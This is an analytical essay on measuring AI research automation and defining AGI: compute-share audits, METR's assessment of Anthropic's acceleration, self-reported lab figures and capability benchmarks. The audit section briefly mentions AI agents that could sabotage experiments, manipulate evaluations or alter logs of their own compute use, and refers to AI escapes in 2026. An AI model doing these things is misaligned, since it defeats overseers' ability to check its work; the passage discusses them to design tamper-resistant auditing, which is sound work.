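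Measurements can also overstate the speed-up. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. METR also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade. A laboratory could double its progress on those tasks while its progress on messier work, such as deciding what to study, hardly changed.

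Even a perfect measurement of speed would not establish its cause. When METR investigated Anthropic's acceleration, it considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as other explanations. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR concluded these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. The distinction is sensible, but it means the cause identified can depend on whether someone asks what started the acceleration or what sustains it.

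Causes also overlap, which is why the losses in Cotra's farming example add up to more than 100%. Suppose a laboratory normally makes 10 discoveries a month. It would make 12 with either better agents or more chips alone, but 20 with both. Taking away either one would lose 8 of the 10 extra discoveries, so each seems to account for 80% of the gain. Anthropic's condition that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling would hold, but someone could make an equally good case for the chips.

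This uncertainty remains even with access to a company's private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

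Anthropic's wording allows for such doubts, since AI's role in the doubling only has to be plausible and the company only has to expect the doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. This is reasonable for a safety threshold, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is finished and precautions may come too late. But a laboratory that used the same wording to define AGI could declare that it had AGI based on its own forecast.

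## What the laboratories' figures show, and who can check them

No laboratory appears to publish its compute share. OpenAI's July 2026 statement about internal coding inference came closest, but it gave only how much a share had grown, not how large it was. Anthropic and OpenAI publish other figures on how much of their research AI does, most of which they measured themselves. The main outside check is METR's assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence before METR published the assessment.

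### Metrics a laboratory could report

In their March 2026 paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate how easily companies could collect each one and how sensitive the information would be. These are the three that deal most directly with labour and compute:

| Metric | What a company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of human researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
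| Compute distribution | Compute used for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of R&D spending | High | Moderate |

The capital share has a simple formula:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100

Total R&D spending includes labour, compute and everything else. Companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes, so calculating the metric would take little extra work. Chan and colleagues expect the metric to rise as AI takes over people's work, because money moves from salaries to compute.

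But the capital share can rise for other reasons. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff and other costs, a capital share of 60%. If it replaces $10 million of staff with agents that use $10 million of compute, the share rises to 70%. If instead the price of compute goes up by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 69%. An outsider who saw only the capital share could not tell automation from a price increase. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the capital share with the compute distribution, which would help here because internal inference would take a larger part of the compute in the first case but not in the second.

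Even together, these metrics would not give the compute share, because the compute distribution doesn't separate people's experiments from those that agents chose.

Two of the other metrics cover decisions. One is a survey of whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged in high-stakes choices, such as launching a training run. The other is a list of what agents may do without human approval. Neither measures compute. Chan and colleagues also warn that the list may not match practice, because human approval can be perfunctory.

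Headcount may give little warning of full automation, because human labour could become more valuable as automation advances. A company could keep hiring researchers until shortly before it no longer needed them. Chan and colleagues also describe a laboratory that has automated everything except one step, such as setting the direction of research. Its metrics could show extensive automation while progress was hardly any faster. If it then automated the last step, progress might speed up enormously, but the metrics would barely change.

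### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about themselves

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". In September 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

Those models might overstate Claude's share of the work, but if Anthropic used the same rating method in both months, a constant bias can't explain the rise. The models attributed less than 1% of the work to Claude in February, so they can't have misattributed much human-led work to it then. Either Claude led more of the work by August, or the rating models had changed, or the work had become harder to judge.

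The index measures work, so it doesn't imply a compute share of 26%. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 projects. If each of its projects uses 1 unit of compute and each of the others uses 10, Claude's projects account for 3% of the compute. If its projects use 10 units and the others use 1, they account for 78%. An auditor would also have to find out who chose the experiments within each project, since a supervisor might choose all of them.

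OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its research-intern milestone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This figure excludes failed tasks, so if the agents completed 60% of all such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help. OpenAI's definition of a research intern allows for human help, but agents that need this much of it could not replace its researchers.

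The most widely repeated figures are about code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its main codebase, in May 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after filing to go public. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

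Kwa (2026), writing for METR, nevertheless infers from the eightfold figure that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and stresses that others at METR disagree with him. A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a researcher's output is

(code)^c × (other work)^(1 − c)

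where c is the weight of coding in the job. If coding has a weight of one third and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output. At a weight of one half, output rises 2.8-fold. But if only half of the new code is as useful as the old, the increases fall to 1.6-fold and 2-fold. Someone would have to read a sample of the code to choose between these figures.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

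METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic gave it data on training, compute and the scores of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also studied staffing figures and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people.

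METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, to compare how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Since then, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with earlier |
| --- | --- |
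| METR's main measurement | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other laboratories included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices give anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would mean that 1.9 is too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would be a reason to distrust the 1.4.

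Outsiders could not have produced the main estimate themselves, because it relies on models they can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models are evidence against this because they improved faster than the old rate, but three models over a few months are a short trend.

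The baseline is also uncertain. METR warned, Infobae reports, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration would be a return to normal. But according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

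METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't by itself rule out other explanations involving chips, since a laboratory could also speed up its research by giving its staff more compute for experiments. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, although Lorica reports that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

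The 80% figure affects whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. If Anthropic's rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, AI added 0.72, and the rate without AI would now be 1.18. Anthropic would then be progressing nearly twice as fast as before, but only about 1.6 times (1.9/1.18) as fast as it would now without AI, so AI would not have doubled its current rate.

This helps reconcile METR's estimate with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in the report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

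The two versions of that August report also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and told Anthropic that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

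In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. In its system card for Opus 5.5 that month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

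Anthropic's public report in August understated how much its AI could do, although a company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate. The company had a reason to be cautious, since crossing the threshold would oblige it to take further safety measures, but it may also have been unsure. Outsiders therefore can't correct a laboratory's figures by assuming that it always exaggerates.

### What employees report

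Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model in October said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

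Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos made its employees four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines what that would mean literally. Anthropic would have to value keeping its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

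METR has found similar problems with other surveys. In May, it concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty people generally have in estimating such effects. Respondents to METR's own survey (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

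Even if the polls were right about labour, they would not show how much faster research was going, or even whether progress had doubled. If Anthropic's staff supplied 12 times as much labour, labour and experiment compute mattered equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them were 1, algorithms would improve about 3.5 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, algorithms and growth in compute contribute equally to ordinary progress, so overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, with labour and compute in balance at the start, overall progress would be only 1.4 times as fast. Both results fall within METR's plausible range.

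### What Anthropic removed

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information.

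This affects some conclusions more than others. Readers know the main estimate of 1.9, its interval and how it changed under other methods, so they can see that it is fragile. They know much less about why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR also saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, and Infobae reports that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which may be the most useful part of the assessment for anyone trying to settle how easily labour can replace experiments.

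Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but a much weaker one for hiding a percentage that shows only how much of the work AI does. Chan and colleagues rate a full breakdown of compute use as highly sensitive because it could show competitors a company's resources and priorities, but a single compute share would reveal much less.

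METR does not accept payment for this work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund the organisation and that members of its team disagreed about the findings. Refusing payment avoids one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its data still has some reason to stay on good terms with that company. METR's public complaint that the August report understated the acceleration suggests that this dependence did not silence it.

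### Evidence from research itself

A laboratory's models can improve quickly on benchmarks without becoming much better at research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's estimate is consistent with this, since it covers only well-specified tasks and concerns a different company. But if Naam is right, a rising index score is poor evidence that agents can take over the parts of research that are hardest to specify.

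Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on those parts more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol.

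Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges already had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them harder to please. Still, the experiment separates skills that the laboratories' figures combine. Under Anthropic's count of merged code, these agents would have received credit for all the code they wrote. In a compute-share audit, they would have received credit for every experiment they chose, regardless of the judges' verdict.

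A laboratory could use the same design, with its own unpublished questions and human graders who didn't know which results came from agents. That would address two weaknesses in the published evidence, because the questions could not have leaked into training data and the laboratory's models would not be grading themselves.

### What an auditor would have to log

To calculate the compute share, an auditor would need a record of every job run on the laboratory's research chips. Most of this information probably exists already, except for the reasons behind each experiment.

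| Record | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Chips used, their type, and start and end times | Converts all jobs to one unit, such as H100-hours |
| Type of job | Separates experiments from final training runs, customer service and the running of agents |
| Request or agent session that led to the job | Shows who chose the experiment and how much the original request specified |
| Changes made before approval | Distinguishes a real decision from an automatic click |
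| Outcome, and whether anyone used it | Identifies crashes and experiments run only to fill idle chips |

Chan and colleagues suggest that one automatic classifier could label the jobs on a cluster and another could label the logs of agents and chats. This would make it practical to handle millions of jobs. But if the laboratory's own model did the labelling, the result would have the same weakness as Anthropic's index. The auditor would have to check a random sample by hand and publish how often the classifiers were wrong.

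Such checks would be feasible. If tracing one job to the decision behind it took two hours, a sample of 200 jobs would take ten 40-hour weeks. That is a little over a third of the time METR's two and a half people spent at Anthropic, which was about 27 working weeks in total.

The auditor would also need to check that the log was complete. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 identical chips for experiments and agents. In a 30-day month, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the log credits 3 million to AI researchers and 3.5 million to people, the compute share is 46%, but 700,000 chip-hours are missing from the log. That share is correct if the missing hours were idle, but if agents used them without a record, the true share is 51% and the laboratory has passed the threshold for AGI. Electricity records or the cloud provider's bills could show which was true.

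Agents must not be able to edit the log. Chan and colleagues propose tracking incidents in which AI systems sabotage experiments or manipulate evaluation results, and an agent that could do either could also alter the record of its own compute use. The laboratory would have to store the log on a system its agents cannot reach, which is hard to do, as the escapes of 2026 showed.

Finally, the auditor and the laboratory would have to agree beforehand on what the auditor could publish. At a minimum, the auditor would need to publish the share, its margin of error, the rule for crediting experiments and the proportion of compute in unclear cases. The auditor could also publish each group's compute as an index starting at 100, to show whether a rising share came from dismissing people without disclosing the number of chips. METR's agreement protected its right to state its conclusions but not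 its right to publish the evidence for them. Anthropic has since promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, whom McCandlish describes as separate from METR's project. If they had access to job logs, they could measure the share continuously instead of reconstructing it during a visit of a few weeks.

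## Is research ability general intelligence? Comparison with capability benchmarks

A perfect audit of a laboratory's job logs would show only who chose its experiments. To conclude from it that a system is AGI, a defender of the compute-share test must also assume that any system able to do AI research has general intelligence. Capability benchmarks test for general intelligence more directly, but they have problems too.

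### From research ability to general ability

Much of what a good researcher does would be useful in almost any job. She plans work that may take months, explains it to colleagues, learns from surprising results and gives up on approaches that aren't working. AI systems have trouble with the last of these. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes the coding agent Claude Code failing repeatedly at a chess endgame task. The agent persisted with the same bad strategy instead of checking its proposed positions with chess software it had already loaded. A laboratory would be unlikely to give much compute to an AI researcher with this habit, and a system that had lost the habit would presumably be better at other work too.

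Another argument for the premise is that an AI that was good only at research could use that skill to gain all the others. If it couldn't do bookkeeping, for example, it could collect examples, train a model on them and work out why the model made mistakes. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, suggests that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that fully general AI could follow soon after.

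The main argument against the premise is that AI research may be unusually easy to automate. Researchers do it on computers, write most of it down, and can score many of its steps within hours. It is also the work laboratories most want to automate. Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that every serious laboratory is training for AI research first, because progress there speeds up everything else. He expects research to be automated fairly steadily and other work later and more abruptly. If he is right, a teacher or novelist might notice little change for years before AI quickly became able to do much of their work.

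Paleka lists research tasks that suit this kind of training, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, finding bugs and flagging runs that go wrong. A laboratory can generate many clearly scored examples of these tasks, or record its staff doing them. But Paleka thinks nobody yet knows how to train a system to have good ideas, because the evidence about an idea arrives long after someone has it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had a similar weakness. They did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected the results.

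The easiest parts of research to automate are therefore also the weakest evidence of general ability. If an auditor credits each experiment to whoever submitted the job, AI systems could pass the compute-share test using only the skills on Paleka's list. If the auditor instead credits whoever decided that the experiment was worth running, the systems would also need judgement to pass, which makes the premise more plausible.

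Research ability may be weaker evidence of general ability in an AI system than in a person. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a brilliant physicist could probably learn bookkeeping. AI systems acquire their skills differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. A model trained on millions of research tasks might be excellent at research and still lack the abilities that usually accompany it in people.

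AI systems' abilities were uneven in 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the tasks they could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software and reasoning. At that ratio, a system that could handle a two-hour programming task could manage only one to three minutes of clicking through websites. The gap has probably narrowed. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark.

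Laboratories also have a commercial reason to train AI for other work, as Paleka acknowledges. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes current AI as broad rather than narrow, and reports no sign that language models are developing like AlphaGo, which became far better than any person at one game, Go. The first excellent AI researcher will therefore probably be good at many other things. But this is a forecast about how laboratories will choose to train it, because the ability to do research doesn't by itself imply those other abilities.

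### The researcher and the office worker

Two imagined systems show how research ability can differ from general ability. The first is an AI researcher that chooses better experiments than any person and uses 70% of its laboratory's research compute, but can't run a corner shop. It orders too much milk, forgets regular customers and pays a false invoice. Falling for a scam like this was a realistic weakness, at least recently. Todd lists managing a vending machine during an attempted scam among the things that AI did worse than almost anyone in early 2026.

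This laboratory has AGI according to the compute-share test, but few people would call a system that can't run a shop generally intelligent. A defender of the test can reply that the system could build an AI shopkeeper. Suppose this took 500 attempts of three months each. The system could run the attempts in 500 shops at once, at great expense, or in a single shop over 125 years. It could also simulate the shops, but only if it already knew how customers and dishonest suppliers behave.

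Even if the researcher succeeded in building something with a skill, it might not have that skill itself. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten the world chess champion themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the AGI benchmark designer ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A new shop assistant learns the job in a few weeks in one shop, so a researcher that needed 500 shops would fall well short of human efficiency. At best, its laboratory would have AGI once the shopkeeper worked, which could be long after the compute share passed one half.

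The second system is an all-round office worker. It writes letters, manages budgets, hires contractors, calms angry customers and learns new software in an afternoon. But it can't tell which experiments are worth running, so no laboratory gives it any research compute. It fails the compute-share test, as nearly every adult would. If being unable to do AI research meant that the system lacked general intelligence, most people would lack it too.

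The two cases suggest that research ability is neither sufficient nor necessary for general intelligence. A laboratory with the superb researcher could still change the world much faster than one with the office worker, because its AI systems would be improving AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists three abilities that governments should watch: fully autonomous AI research, sophisticated cyberattacks and expert virology. It recommends basing policy on these abilities instead of on an AGI threshold, since a system could threaten national security and still be unable to fold clothes. These possible effects are a better reason to measure research ability than the claim that it amounts to general intelligence.

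### Grading a system by level

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on performance, or how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, or how wide a range of tasks they can do. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. The same grades apply to narrow systems, so AlphaGo is a Virtuoso at one task. *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as a system at the Competent level across most cognitive tasks.

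The levels measure what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A safety pause like OpenAI's in September 2026 would not change a model's level, even if its compute share fell to zero.

But the superb researcher is hard to classify under the scheme of Morris and colleagues, which labels each system either narrow or general. AI research is much broader than Go and much narrower than everything people do, and a two-way choice omits this intermediate breadth, the most important fact about the researcher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose several degrees of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

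The percentiles are also less exact than they look. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in education and tools, and that there is no agreed way to combine different abilities. An accountant with a spreadsheet, for example, sets a different standard from one with a pencil. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the levels with resisting a sudden change in the meaning of AGI, but notes that there is no fixed procedure for revising them or the benchmarks behind them.

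### Ten domains, equally weighted

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI in more detail, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses psychologists' tests of human abilities to decide which abilities to include. Its ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities that researchers identified from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI.

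| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

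Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test long-term memory storage, a tester might tell the system a grocery list and ask for it again on another day. To test reasoning, the tester might have it sort cards by a rule it must infer from feedback on each choice. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so a tester can use the best questions available at the time. As a result, though, two testers may give the same model different scores.

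The total can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it would forget everything it learned on the job. If the overall score were the lowest domain score instead of the sum, GPT-5 would get 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores. They also warn that a strength can mask a weakness, for example when a system rereads a huge record of past work because it can't remember any of it.

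Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and newer models seem to have no official scores. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran as an agent with suitable software. He doubted that it would reach 100%, or that 100% would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

If the superb researcher worked only with text and code, it could score at most 72% on this test. It would lose all the marks for visual and auditory processing, and the 8 of the 10 marks for working memory that involve sounds or images. The office worker could in principle score 100% without any research judgement, because none of the ten domains tests the ability to judge whether an experiment is worth running. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that could carry out all of AI research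 and development without people, and say that it could arrive before or after AGI.

Google DeepMind has since proposed its own list of ten abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Burnell and colleagues would give each system a profile showing what percentage of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school it outperforms in each area. The tests would be private, and independent auditors would check the results. But the profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find that existing benchmarks poorly cover metacognition, learning and social cognition, which are among the abilities that researchers and shopkeepers both need most.

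### Measuring the length of tasks

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete. METR pays experts to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the experts' time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes of expert time. The agent itself usually works several times faster.

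A system with a horizon of that length can still be unreliable on two-hour tasks. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% time horizons were about five times shorter than 50% ones. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

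Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the time horizon measures something closer to research ability than to general ability. Unlike the other two benchmarks, it would rank the superb researcher above the office worker.

| Measure | Superb researcher | Office worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute share | 70%, so AGI | 0%, so not AGI |
| Levels of AGI | Virtuoso or better, but perhaps only as a narrow system | Competent AGI |
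| Ten-domain score | At most 72% if it uses only text and code | Could reach 100% |
| METR's time horizon | Long | Short, unless it can also program |

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Benchmarks can also give very different results for a single model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, then plan a way to win. People can solve all the games. An AI system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with a human baseline, which ARC Prize set by testing about 500 members of the public.

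In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the model each turn of the game and determines what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning setting off, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

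OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI enabled the two settings for keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the record. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%. The company naturally prefers settings that favour its models, but it also uses these two in its products.

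Both of Astra's scores are informative. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same simple conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. But a human player remembers what she was thinking a move ago, so the adapter's conditions are closer to hers in that respect. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but acknowledge that this has an awkward consequence, similar to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

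The choice of harness is a convention, like the choice of whom to credit for an experiment. Either choice can change the result a great deal while the AI system stays the same. In the invented laboratory, changing who got the credit moved the compute share from 31% to 81%. ARC Prize publishes both of Astra's scores and the conditions behind them, so readers can see the effect of the harness. Even so, much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake in its own coverage.

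### Where each approach does better

Benchmarks measure breadth much better than compute share does, because someone can always add another kind of task, while compute share covers a single occupation. But benchmarks also leave a lot out. AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and its comparison of Astra with proposed tests includes several that nobody had tried on the model.

Compute share is more realistic than the benchmarks because it comes from work that a laboratory needs done. ARC Prize describes the games in ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals. METR's tasks are more practical, but they are self-contained and a computer can grade them. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Epoch AI adds that tasks in real jobs are bundled together and hard to separate, which is one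 reason many ten-minute tasks are still not automated. A laboratory that gives an AI researcher a compute budget has to deal with these difficulties, at least within research.

Because it measures real research, compute share also avoids the saturation that affects benchmarks. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, all within a few months. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Research doesn't run out of hard problems, since each answer tends to raise harder questions. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which would bring them closer to what compute share tries to measure.

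Laboratories can game both approaches, as Goodhart's law predicts. METR notes that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, so benchmarks with automatic scores tend to overstate performance on real work. Keeping questions private or rewording public ones helps. It is unclear which approach is easier to game, but outsiders are more likely to catch gaming on a benchmark because they can run new tests themselves.

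The biggest practical advantage of benchmarks is that outsiders can run them. ARC Prize could test Astra for about $26,000 with the Standard harness, without seeing any of OpenAI's records, whereas nobody can check a compute share without a laboratory's job logs. The advantage is smaller for unreleased models, because outsiders can't use them to run the tests. Within days of the claims that Astra was AGI, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. According to AGI Society, OpenAI attributed the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra.

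A benchmark can give earlier warning than compute share that a model is good at research. It can be run before anyone gives the model a budget, while compute share rises only after a laboratory has begun to rely on its AI researchers. But Paleka argues that how well AI systems do research alone is a poor guide to how fast a laboratory is accelerating, because people and AI systems working together can speed up research long before the systems can work alone. If people were still choosing the experiments, an acceleration definition might detect this speedup, but a test of unaided agents or a compute share would not.

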